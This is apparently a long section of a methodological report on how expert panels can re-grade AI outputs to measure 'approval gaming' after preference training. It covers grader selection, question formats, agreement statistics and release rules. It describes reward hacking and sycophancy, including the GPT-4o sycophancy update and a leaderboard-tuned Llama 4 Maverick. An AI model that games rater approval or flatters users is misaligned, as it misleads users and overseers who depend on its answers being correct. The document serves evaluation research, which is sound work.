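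Surge AI has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes. Its website describes how Microsoft used the company's "generalist and professional expert raters" to compare models on 1,276 tasks, and this service becomes more attractive if LMArena's votes look bad. That doesn't make the 52% wrong, but it gives readers good reason to want the panel members' names, the instructions and the 500 verdicts before relying on the figure.

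LMArena doesn't appear to have responded directly to the 52% figure. It argues in a general statement that its votes are good because people cast them out of interest, on their own questions, and don't have to vote when they're unsure. It also says its voters include subject-matter experts whom labeling firms couldn't hire. LMArena has its own commercial interest in this view, but it has a point about people's own questions, since the person who wrote a question knows what they wanted and a re-grader has to guess. That knowledge helps more in judging whether an answer was useful than whether it was true.

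The two companies are also partly measuring different things. LMArena says its leaderboard is meant to show which models people prefer, whereas Surge wants votes to reward accuracy. A direct test of accuracy would count how often the winning answer contained an error and the losing one didn't. The 52% figure doesn't measure this, because two careful people can disagree about which of two correct answers is better.

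Surge also claims that the leaderboard has damaged the models, and gives the example of a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard. When asked for the time, that version replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. The re-grade can't support the wider claim because it includes no model versions from before such tuning.

### Selecting and testing the graders

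An evaluator should look at what the outputs claim before hiring experts. A dietitian who treats people with pancreatic cancer is the right grader for advice that these patients should avoid fat, and a cancer surgeon may be less suitable despite more years of training. If the same answer also recommends a dose of replacement enzymes, a pharmacist should check that part. Listing the claims in 50 or so outputs usually shows which specialties the panel needs. *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for questions about scientific literature, used this kind of matching when it checked its early votes by having a second expert with a closely related research background judge each example again.

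Qualifications are only a first filter, and a test on items with known answers is more informative. The evaluator gives each candidate a mix of outputs that an independent source, such as hidden tests or a published guideline, has already shown to be right or wrong. The mix includes as many right outputs as wrong ones, because a candidate who rejects everything would get a perfect score if all the outputs were wrong.

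The test also has to be long enough to tell strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose one candidate would catch 90% of errors in the long run and another only 60%. With 20 wrong outputs and a pass mark of 16, the stronger candidate passes about 96% of the time and the weaker one about 5%. With five wrong outputs and a pass mark of four, the weaker candidate passes about a third of the time.

The errors in the test should resemble those the panel will meet. A candidate who catches an obviously absurd error has shown only that they read the answer. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study almost always noticed when a response belonged to a different prompt, but reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, people caught most of the swapped digits but fewer than a third of the figures that didn't fit the definitions.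 The best test items are therefore the trained model's own mistakes, where another source can confirm them. The evaluator should keep these items out of the main study and add a few new ones to the graders' ordinary work, to check whether they stay accurate after they've been hired.

People with a stake in the result shouldn't grade. This excludes the developer's employees, who may want the gap between approval ratings and expert grades to be small, and a labeling company that would profit from a large one. It also excludes anyone whose own answers are under review. Researchers who designed the study know what they hope to find, so they should at most settle obvious clerical questions. Krichevsky and colleagues say they used authors as graders because they needed people with particular levels of expertise. A small team may have no alternative, but it can at least have one outsider grade the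 same outputs.

Hiding the source of the answers reduces the effect of any stake a grader has in the result that the evaluator has missed. This is easier when comparing a model before and after RLHF, where a language model wrote all the answers, than when comparing doctors with ChatGPT. But RLHF can change a model's style enough to reveal which version wrote an answer. As in the medication study, the evaluator can ask the graders to guess the source of each answer after they've finished grading. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, readers should treat the result with more caution.

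### Using two panels

Even qualified panelists may share habits. Dietitians from one hospital may all follow the same local guideline, and graders from one labeling company may all have learned the same rules for what counts as an error. The evaluator can check for this by recruiting a second panel by a different route. For example, one panel could come from a professional association and the other from a labeling company, with no contact between them. Both should pass the same test and judge the same outputs under the same conditions.

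The evaluator should then report the results for each panel separately, because an average would hide the difference. Since both panels re-grade the same approvals, the change in the approval rate is the same for both, and only the change in correctness can differ. With $\Delta C_A$ and $\Delta C_B$ for the changes in correctness that panels A and B find,

$$\text{gap}_A - \text{gap}_B = \Delta C_B - \Delta C_A.$$

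Suppose approval rises from 60% to 70% after training. Panel A judges 61% of outputs correct both before and after, and the stricter panel B judges 51% correct both times. The gap between approval and correctness grows by 10 points for both panels, so B's strictness doesn't affect the growth. But if B's figure falls from 51% to 46%, its gap grows by 15 points. B is then objecting to something in the newer outputs that A isn't, which could be a real error that A's members don't know about or a style that B's members dislike.

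The choice of panel affects the false-approval rate for any one version more than it affects the change in that rate after training. A panel's strictness helps determine which outputs count as wrong, so even if it stays the same before and after training, it can shift the rate for both versions. Suppose one panel gives false-approval rates of 30% before training and 48% after, and another gives 45% and 62%. The panels disagree about how often raters err, but both find that the rate rose by 17 or 18 points, so the conclusion about training is fairly safe.

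A second panel costs about as much as the first. An evaluator who can't afford to have it re-grade every output can give it a random sample from each version, including outputs that the raters rejected. This is much better than re-grading only the outputs on which the first panel overruled the raters, because that would miss errors that both overlooked.

The two panels' verdicts also have to be independent of any shared AI tool. If graders in both panels paste the outputs into the same chatbot, their verdicts will agree for reasons unrelated to their expertise. Wen and colleagues blocked copying, but a grader could still consult a chatbot on a phone. It may be more realistic to allow AI tools openly and have graders record which ones they used.

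### When the model is better than the panel

Recruiting people who clearly know more than the model is getting harder. In Kumar and colleagues' study, three models released between August 2024 and March 2025 judged empathy almost as consistently as the experts and more consistently than the crowd, and newer models are much more capable. The physicians surveyed by Brooks and colleagues preferred AI answers to those of other physicians. Neither study shows that the models were more accurate than the experts, but an evaluator can no longer assume that the experts are more accurate. Experts also reject good work; METR's software maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted.

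As a model improves, a larger share of the outputs a panel calls wrong are actually right. Suppose a panel catches 90% of wrong outputs but rejects 10% of right ones. Suppose also that raters approve 40% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones however good the model is, and that their mistakes are independent of the panel's.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | 300 | 50 |
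| Wrong outputs the panel rejects | 270 | 45 |
| Right outputs the panel rejects | 70 | 95 |
| True false-approval rate | 40% | 40% |
| Measured false-approval rate | 50% | 74% |

The measured rate rises by 24 points in this example even though the outputs have not become more convincing. It rises because most of the outputs that the panel calls wrong after training are actually right, and the raters approve most of those. An evaluator who didn't know the panel's error rate would report a strong case of approval gaming in a model that had greatly improved.

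To guard against this, the evaluator can give the model the same qualifying test as the candidates. If the model judges the items more accurately than the panel does, the panel's unsupported verdicts shouldn't serve as gold labels. The model must not have seen the items in training, or its score will be too high.

Experts can still be useful here, because confirming a specific error takes less skill than finding one. A programmer who couldn't have found a bug may easily confirm it by running an input that makes the program fail. The evaluator can therefore count only the rejections backed by evidence that someone else can check, such as a failing test, a source passage that contradicts the output, or a faulty step in a calculation. This removes many mistaken rejections, but graders will still miss errors.

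AI systems can help graders find more errors. Each grader first records a verdict alone, then checks each item on a model's list of possible errors and gives a final verdict. This model should come from a different developer than the model under evaluation, since related models are more likely to share blind spots. The list may also convince graders of errors that don't exist. Some seeded items are correct, so the evaluator can test for this by checking whether graders reject those items more often after reading the list.

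For some outputs, neither experts nor AI systems will produce checkable evidence that the output is right or wrong. The evaluator should count these as unsettled and calculate the false-approval rate twice, once as if they were all right and once as if they were all wrong. Suppose the panel confirms 100 outputs as wrong, of which raters approved 40, and can't settle another 50, of which raters approved 45. The false-approval rate is 40% if the unsettled outputs are all right and 57% if they're all wrong. If the ranges for the two versions of the model overlap, the evaluator will need hidden tests or later outcomes to settle more outputs.

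## What the experts are asked to judge

Even a well-chosen panel can miss errors if the evaluator asks it the wrong question. An expert asked which of two answers is better weighs correctness together with completeness, tone, length and layout. Approval gaming produces wrong answers that do well on those other qualities, so the expert may favor the same outputs the raters did. Style has less influence if the evaluator asks whether a particular claim is true and what evidence supports the expert's answer.

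### One answer graded four ways

Suppose a patient with pancreatic cancer who is losing weight asks a chatbot what to eat. The chatbot recommends small, frequent meals and low-fat foods, explains that the pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, and suggests asking about enzyme capsules. All of this is sound except the low-fat advice. A second chatbot says only that the patient shouldn't cut out fat and should see a dietitian. The table shows one possible verdict on the first answer from each form of grading.

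| Form | Question to the expert | Possible verdict on the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | How good is this answer, from 1 to 5? | 4, because it is clear and mostly right |
| Pairwise preference | Which answer is better? | This one, because it tells the patient more |
| Rubric | Does it cover meal size, enzymes and digestion, in plain language? | 4 of 4 |
| Claim by claim | Is each claim true, and what shows it? | Fail, because patient leaflets contradict the low-fat advice |

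A careful dietitian might catch the mistake using any of these forms, but only the last one requires the dietitian to judge the low-fat advice specifically. On the others, the answer's three good points can outweigh the dangerous one.

Checking claims has the opposite weakness, since it can miss what an answer leaves out. If the chatbot had recommended only small, frequent meals, every claim would be true, but the patient wouldn't hear about enzymes. The answer would pass the claim check but fail the rubric. A claim-by-claim form therefore also needs a question about omissions.

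A rubric can include an item for the low-fat advice only if its author thinks of that mistake. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a Polish study in which an AI judge marked three AI-written rulings for a professional exam. The judge had the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends defining such disqualifying errors in advance, though nobody has tested whether this would have changed the AI judge's scores.

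Preferences can also diverge from correctness when the graders are lawyers. Thomson Reuters had 35 attorney editors write their own queries and compare anonymous answers from its Thomson system and a competitor (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). On legal queries, the editors preferred Thomson's answers in at least 54% of comparisons with each competitor and the competitor's in at most 33%. But when they rated each answer separately for legal soundness, Thomson scored 87.4 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the competitors, scored 88.6. Thomson's advantage over that model was mainly in completeness and usefulness. Those are good reasons to prefer an answer, but they provide almost no evidence about which system made more legal errors.

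The soundness score is also hard to interpret because "somewhat" counted as half a point. A score of 87.4 could mean that about 13% of the answers were unsound or that about 25% were somewhat sound, with the rest fully sound in either case.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the same experts' judgments can depend on the question they are asked. Four computer scientists ranked AI-written research reports by overall preference, and the researchers compared their rankings with an automated score for how well each report covered the necessary points. The rankings matched the score on 25% of pairs. When the researchers asked the same experts directly about coverage, agreement rose to 58%. The sample was only 60 pairs, but the increase is large and suggests that the experts' overall preferences depended mostly on things other than coverage.

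A preference also can't supply the verdict on each output that the false-approval rate requires.

### JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise preferences with rubric scores from the same pool of practicing lawyers. The 30 tasks came from a private collection built by Harvey, a legal AI company. They included drafting an email about a merger agreement and finding weaknesses in a motion. Harvey's legal experts had written a rubric for each task.

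The researchers needed outputs of known quality, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write at three levels. They prompted it to make its analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance all "excellent", all "good" or all "intermediate". It wrote 50 versions for each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one output from each of the three levels and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task.

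| | Pairwise preference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Comparisons won by the higher-quality output | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the rubric, the second row compares the scores a lawyer gave to two outputs and counts a tie as half a win. Guessing would give 50%. The third row first combines all the lawyers' judgments on a task. A value of 1 would mean the combined order was right every time.

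The preferences did better on both measures, but the figure of 0.908 overstates how reliable individual lawyers were. Each comparison received 17 votes on average. If 17 people each independently favor the better output 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. With three people, the majority will be right only 74% of the time, and few re-grading studies can afford 17 experts per output.

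Pooling helped much less with the rubric. Even the average scores put a given pair of levels in the right order on only 53–60% of tasks. One reason is that outputs from different levels earned the same points on about three-quarters of the rubric's items.

The study can't show whether lawyers agree more with one another when they apply a rubric or when they choose between two outputs, because only three pairs of outputs were compared by more than one lawyer. Lawyers who applied the rubric to the same text agreed moderately. When two lawyers compared different texts from the same two levels, they favored the same level 55% of the time.

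Length further complicates the result, because the higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 earlier comparisons, but replaced the lower-quality output with a new one that was longer than the excellent output. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent output's original advantage over chance. The longer replacements may also have contained more useful analysis, so the length effect may not be purely a bias toward long answers.

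Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), a summary by the company that recruited most of the lawyers, suggests that the advantage is a property of the method. The length test makes this less convincing. Nagl, who works on rubric-based grading, adds that the three levels differ in every quality at once, while real answers differ in which issues they cover, which is what rubrics are designed to detect.

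Lawyers with 20 or more years' experience chose the higher-quality output only 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, but they may have valued something the prompt hadn't varied.

The study's most important limit for re-grading is that its levels don't represent correctness. A memo that Claude wrote at the "intermediate" level may have been shorter and shallower but no less accurate. The study therefore shows that preferences were better than these rubrics at detecting fuller legal work, but not which is better at detecting false statements. It also used fixed outputs, so it didn't test the effects of training.

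Experiments with AI judges suggest why comparing two answers could be both more sensitive and easier to distort than scoring each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a judge had liked less and made it more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the verdicts implied by separate scores. In another test, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Seeing two answers together may draw attention to any difference between them, whether or not it matters. People may not behave the same way, but the length test with lawyers suggests they might.

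Agreement between experts doesn't show that they are judging the right thing. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when scoring them, on every quality they judged, but they could still have been agreeing about something irrelevant.

### Turning an answer into claims

The evaluator should give all re-graders the same list of claims. When Hwang and colleagues let experts choose which claims to check in a report, the experts' verdicts on its citations matched an AI judge's 50–63% of the time. The match rose to 69–75% after the researchers fixed the claims in advance, since some of the earlier disagreement had come from checking different sentences.

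Each item should contain only one claim. Chen and colleagues give an example from their automated grading of a report on New York defamation law. To meet one item, the report had to say that people cannot sue over a pure opinion but can sue over one that implies undisclosed facts. The grader marked the item as met because of a sentence that covers only pure opinions. Splitting the item in two would have made the omission visible.

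For each claim, the expert records whether it is true, false or impossible to determine, gives the evidence, and says whether a mistake would matter to the user. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining these verdicts into one for the whole output. A simple rule is to count an output as wrong if it contains at least one false claim that matters.

If experts mark an output wrong whenever it contains a false claim, longer answers will fail more often. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 46% chance. Training often makes answers longer, so the share of wrong outputs could rise even if the model's individual claims are as accurate as before. Reporting the error rate per claim as well as per output would reveal this.

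The experts should also answer the raters' question before they check any claims. If raters judged whether an answer was helpful and experts judge only whether it is true, some of their disagreement will come from the different questions. If the experts also find the answer helpful and then discover a false claim in it, the raters' question was part of the problem, and replacing the raters with experts wouldn't have solved it.

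### Grading conditions

Re-graders shouldn't know how the raters voted. Nagl cites research in which graders were drawn toward a grade they had already seen. When an AI judge disagreed with experts about which passages were relevant, Hwang and colleagues showed the experts its reasoning. The experts stood by their own answer only 15–17% of the time, and otherwise switched or accepted both answers as reasonable. They may have been right to reconsider, but their second verdicts were no longer independent. In a re-grading study, this effect would make the false-approval rate look too low. To detect it, the evaluator can show the votes to a random subset of graders and check whether they side with the raters more often than the other graders.

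Re-graders shouldn't know which model wrote an output. If they can tell, they will judge identical text differently depending on its source. The evaluator can test for this by including a few outputs that both models produced word for word.

The experts, like the raters, need to see outputs in random order, because fatigue can change their standards even within a day. If they grade all the "before" outputs first, the evaluator can't distinguish fatigue from an effect of training. With a random order, the rejection rate may still climb during the day, but it will climb equally for both versions. If experts compare pairs, the evaluator should also randomize which output appears on the left, so that a habit of choosing the left one doesn't look like a preference for one model.

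Removing style cues helps experts concentrate on content. The evaluator can give every output the same font and heading style and delete greetings and emojis. But the ordinary raters must see the original version, because its style may be what persuades them. The experts' version must keep the wording of the claims, since deleting "probably" can turn a cautious statement into a false one.

Reformatting outputs before experts judge them can have side effects. Hwang and colleagues put all the reports into one format, and their experts ranked reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the automated score did. The researchers suspect that their edits spoiled the intended presentation of Elicit's reports. If style cues remain, features such as length and headings will help predict the verdicts even among outputs with equally accurate claims. In JudgmentBench, such features predicted the lawyers'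 preferences moderately better than chance.

Experts also need a way to say that they can't determine whether a claim is true. Yang and colleagues allowed no ties and told the lawyers to choose even when it felt like a coin toss. This suits a ranking, but a re-grading study would then count some correct outputs as errors. If experts can't check 40 correct outputs and guess on each, they will reject about 20 of them. Forced guesses show up as vague reasons and as verdicts that change when the same expert sees the output again. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) allowed ties when medical specialists compared answers on five separate qualities. A claim-by-claim form should also distinguish "cannot determine" from "does not apply", as Nagl recommends for rubrics.

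If experts must give a reason for a verdict, others can check it. Nagl separates three questions about a quotation given as evidence: whether it appears in the text, whether it means what the grader says, and whether it justifies the verdict. A program can answer only the first. An omission can't be quoted, so the expert has to explain what is missing and why it matters. Comments were optional in JudgmentBench. Without reasons, the evaluator can count rejections but can't tell how many were for a false claim and how many for dislike of the tone.

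The evaluator also mixes items with known verdicts into the experts' work. These items can show whether a rise in rejections comes from a change in the outputs or in the graders. Exam boards hide scripts with known scores among the others for this purpose.

Altered copies of one answer are especially useful as known items. Nagl proposes them for testing AI judges, and they should work for people too. Padding an answer with true but empty sentences or adding an invented source shouldn't improve its verdict, and rewording it without changing the meaning shouldn't affect the verdict. Each copy should go to a different expert, so that nobody recognizes the test. If padded or reworded copies consistently get better verdicts, the experts are responding to style.

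### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Careful verdicts are of little use if a developer can set them aside whenever users like the model. OpenAI describes such a decision in its account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Before each release, experienced staff talked with the new model in informal "vibe checks". Some of them were concerned about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had been discussing that risk for a while but had no pre-release test for it.

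OpenAI later called its decision to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts "the wrong call". The favorable user test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The update had added a reward based on the same kind of clicks, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on the test. The testers' doubts were vaguer but came from a more independent source.

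OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. This gives testers more influence, but the company didn't say how strong their doubts have to be. A developer under pressure to release could still decide each time that the doubts were too weak.

A written rule, agreed before anyone sees the results, makes this harder. For example, a developer could commit to delaying a release if the false-approval rate rises by more than five points on questions that both versions get wrong, or if two experts independently confirm a dangerous claim that the earlier version didn't make. User preference couldn't override either condition. Such a rule will sometimes delay a good model, and the developer should take that into account when choosing the thresholds.

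The rule also has to cover failures that nobody anticipated. OpenAI, for example, did not ask its testers about sycophancy. The grading form can include a space for other concerns, and the rule can require a targeted study when two experts independently report a similar one. For GPT-4o, experts could have read both versions' replies to 200 users who stated a false belief or proposed a rash plan, and marked each passage that endorsed it. OpenAI had only a feeling that something was off, and this study would have let it compare how often each version endorsed such beliefs and plans.

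## Handling disagreement and error among the experts

Experts who grade the same answer on the same form can still reach different verdicts. If two out of three reject an answer that the raters approved, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the approval as an error, and the rule for such cases can change the measured error share severalfold. Experts can also agree and all be wrong. The evaluator therefore has to find out why the experts disagree and, separately, estimate how often they are mistaken.

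### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict, can be misleading when most outputs are fine. Suppose two experts each reject 5 of 100 answers, but never the same one. They agree on 90% of the answers, although they haven't agreed on a single error. Two people who each rejected 5% of the answers at random would agree about as often.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the graders' disagreement with the disagreement that would result from shuffling all their verdicts:

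$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the example, it is −0.05. If each expert had rejected 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, alpha would be 0.80.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a common alternative when graders give scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

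$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The second term in the denominator covers consistent differences in strictness between graders. The third covers everything else, such as mistakes and disagreements over particular answers. Averaging the scores of several graders divides both terms by the number of graders, so the average is more reliable than a single grader's score.

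Both statistics also fall when the answers are close in quality, because there is less difference to detect. The seven students who compared pairs of stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had an average alpha of 0.07. The ICC for an average of five readers was about 0.27, compared with 0.60 in an earlier study whose stories varied more in quality. But all seven chose the same story in a few pairs where one was clearly better. If training removes a model's obvious errors, the panel's alpha may fall even if the experts grade just as well. The evaluator should therefore report alpha separately for the versions before and after training, along with the share of outputs that each expert rejected.

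Under a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. Both cutoffs are conventions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count of 22 published agreement statistics and finds no clear threshold for a good result. Some of the people interviewed for the paper aimed for high agreement mainly because reviewers expect it.

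### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to grade AI answers about mental health. They wrote 90 messages of the kind a distressed person might send, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

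The psychiatrists had 4 to 13 years' experience. They used a form that described what each score meant, and spent 90 minutes together going through it, grading practice answers and discussing where their scores differed. Each then scored all 360 answers alone, from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
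|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical help and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every ICC for a single psychiatrist was poor by the usual guideline. The ICC over all the scores was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers.

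Jafari and colleagues report that the three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each answer's scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The average difference for hallucinations was also 0.60, but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The differences between topics are modest. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 3 would differ from their mean by an average of 0.44.

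Much of the disagreement arose because some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others. The widest gap was on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the chatbot's limits and advised professional help. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.82 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

A steady gap between the psychiatrists' scores is a more likely explanation for the alpha of −0.203 than the one Jafari and colleagues give, which is that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. If one expert gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though their scores never move in opposite directions. The small positive ICC for the same quality also suggests that the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together slightly.

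After the grading, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and considered an answer's boundaries adequate if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. B said there is no objective test for a good response, and cared most about empathy and practical steps because a safe but cold answer may drive the person away. C stressed that a chatbot lacks information about the user's culture, isolation and access to care, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly stated that it came from an AI and not a professional.

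The researchers conclude that further training or adjudication wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and long discussion might only make the experts conform.

### Clinical philosophy or an unclear form

That conclusion is fair on whether a chatbot should always say it isn't a professional, but the form probably caused some of the dispute. It reserved a 4 for answers that clearly stated the chatbot's role and recommended professional care when needed, and a 2 for answers that had no disclaimer and went too far into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommended a doctor, offered no diagnosis and didn't mention being an AI fits neither description. Psychiatrist A apparently scored such answers on the recommendation, and psychiatrist C on the missing disclaimer. If the form had asked separately whether the answer contained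 a disclaimer and whether it recommended a doctor, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on almost every answer. They would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, which is a decision for the developer.

The form also contradicts part of the researchers' account of psychiatrist C. They conclude that C saw the answers as the most harmful because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. But the form defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, so C apparently found the answers the least harmful. This makes it harder to trace all of C's scores to one consistent outlook, although it doesn't undermine C's explanation about disclaimers.

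The study had only three psychiatrists, one for each philosophy, so nobody can separate the effect of a philosophy from that of the person who holds it. Without C, the dispute over boundaries would have been much smaller, since A's and B's averages were only 0.28 points apart. No psychiatrist graded the same answer twice, so the study can't show how much of the variation came from individual psychiatrists grading inconsistently. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which seems right, because it shows that trained experts can disagree this much about fixed outputs but not how often they do.

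Clinicians agreed far more in a study of a similar subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians grade 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. Most of the conversations involved a user at some risk of suicide. The grading form had 30 items about specific behavior, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and a fixed rule turned these items into ratings on five aspects of safety. The clinicians trained beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 17% of the ratings, compared with about 72% if the ratings had been shuffled, so alpha was 0.77. In an early trial of the same safety test, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians' ratings matched only 36–48% of the time, depending on the aspect. The two studies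 used different clinicians and different statistics, but the more specific form and the training probably explain much of the improvement.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have shared a company standard. They still had some stark disagreements, most commonly with one clinician calling the chatbot's behavior best practice and another thinking it had high potential for harm.

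Experts may also fail to apply the standards they describe. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts, three from language research and six from the IT industry, who had scored AI-written business proposals. The researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each expert. When they added the expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background, the model matched seven experts' scores less often and only one expert's more often. This is weak evidence that people misdescribe their own standards, because the model was small and may have been bad at applying any criteria. The experts also described their criteria after scoring, and their views might have changed in between.

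A more direct test was to have the experts score some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. Those percentages could come from as few as eight repeated scores, so the exact figure means little. The check is still useful, and any re-grading study can do it by including some outputs twice, far enough apart that the expert won't remember them. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing in which only 56 reported such a check.

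### Why experts disagree and how to respond

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarizes an earlier scheme that sorts disagreements into four groups by cause, and Harvey and colleagues use a similar one. The table applies these causes to advice for patients with pancreatic cancer.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An expert skims past the advice to eat low-fat food | Point out the passage and ask for a second look |
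| Missing information | The right enzyme dose depends on a meal that the user didn't describe | Supply the detail, or allow "cannot determine" |
| Ambiguous instructions | The form doesn't say whether leaving out enzymes makes an answer wrong | Rewrite the rule and have everyone re-grade the affected answers |
| Different standards | One expert fails every medical answer without a disclaimer | Report the results under each standard |

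The wrong remedy for disagreement can waste money and treat graders unfairly. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who took low agreement as proof of careless work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Withholding pay doesn't help if the instructions were unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of labeling "Berlin" in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Because the instructions don't cover cities that stand for governments, one careful person may mark it as a place and another as an organization.

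The experts' reasons usually reveal why they disagree. An expert who made a slip changes the verdict after seeing the relevant passage. When information is missing, the experts have imagined different users. When the instructions are ambiguous, they describe the answer in the same way but interpret the form differently. If none of this explains the disagreement, the experts are applying different standards. The pattern of verdicts also helps identify the cause, because slips are scattered across experts and outputs, while an unclear rule or a different standard tends to make one expert consistently stricter on one item, as psychiatrist C was on boundaries.

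Adjudication is a way to work through these disputes and record their outcomes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a procedure in which two people re-graded disputed items without seeing each other's verdicts, then discussed the items on which they differed. The design is sensible, but both graders were authors of the study and could see the original label and two AI models' reasoning as they graded, either of which could have influenced their verdicts.

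A re-grading study can let experts reconsider their verdicts without pressure from colleagues. The evaluator locks each expert's first verdict, then shows the experts each other's evidence without names and asks for a second verdict in private, so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. Someone who doesn't know which model version produced the output records the cause of the dispute and any change of verdict. If the experts still disagree, that person records a split. The evaluator should calculate alpha from the first verdicts, because discussion raises agreement whether or not it improves accuracy.

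Giving the most senior expert the deciding vote may make little difference. In Bentley and colleagues' study, a psychologist with a doctorate graded each conversation alongside two counselors or therapists. The three split two to one on 113 ratings, and the psychologist was in the minority only 7 times, compared with about 38 expected by chance.

### When there is no single gold label

Experts sometimes disagree even when they have the same information, read the question the same way and have seen each other's evidence. There may then be no single correct verdict. This is most likely when the question is what a chatbot ought to do, such as whether every medical answer needs a disclaimer. It's less likely for the low-fat advice, which patient leaflets contradict. Experts may also disagree about a factual question that research hasn't settled. Such a question has a correct answer, but no panel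 can supply it yet, so the evaluator should count the output as unsettled.

Forcing experts to choose a single verdict can hide their agreement that a case is arguable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choices with a form on which graders tick every verdict they find reasonable. Suppose ten experts all think that an answer could reasonably pass or fail. If each has to choose, seven might pass it and three fail it, which would look like disagreement. If they can tick both, all ten will, and their agreement will be visible. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five AI models as judges of toxic language, the usual validation method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable verdicts.

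Averaging the scores doesn't settle a dispute over standards. On the psychiatrists' form, a 3 means that the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive. A's 4 and C's 2 average to a 3, although neither psychiatrist had described the answer that way.

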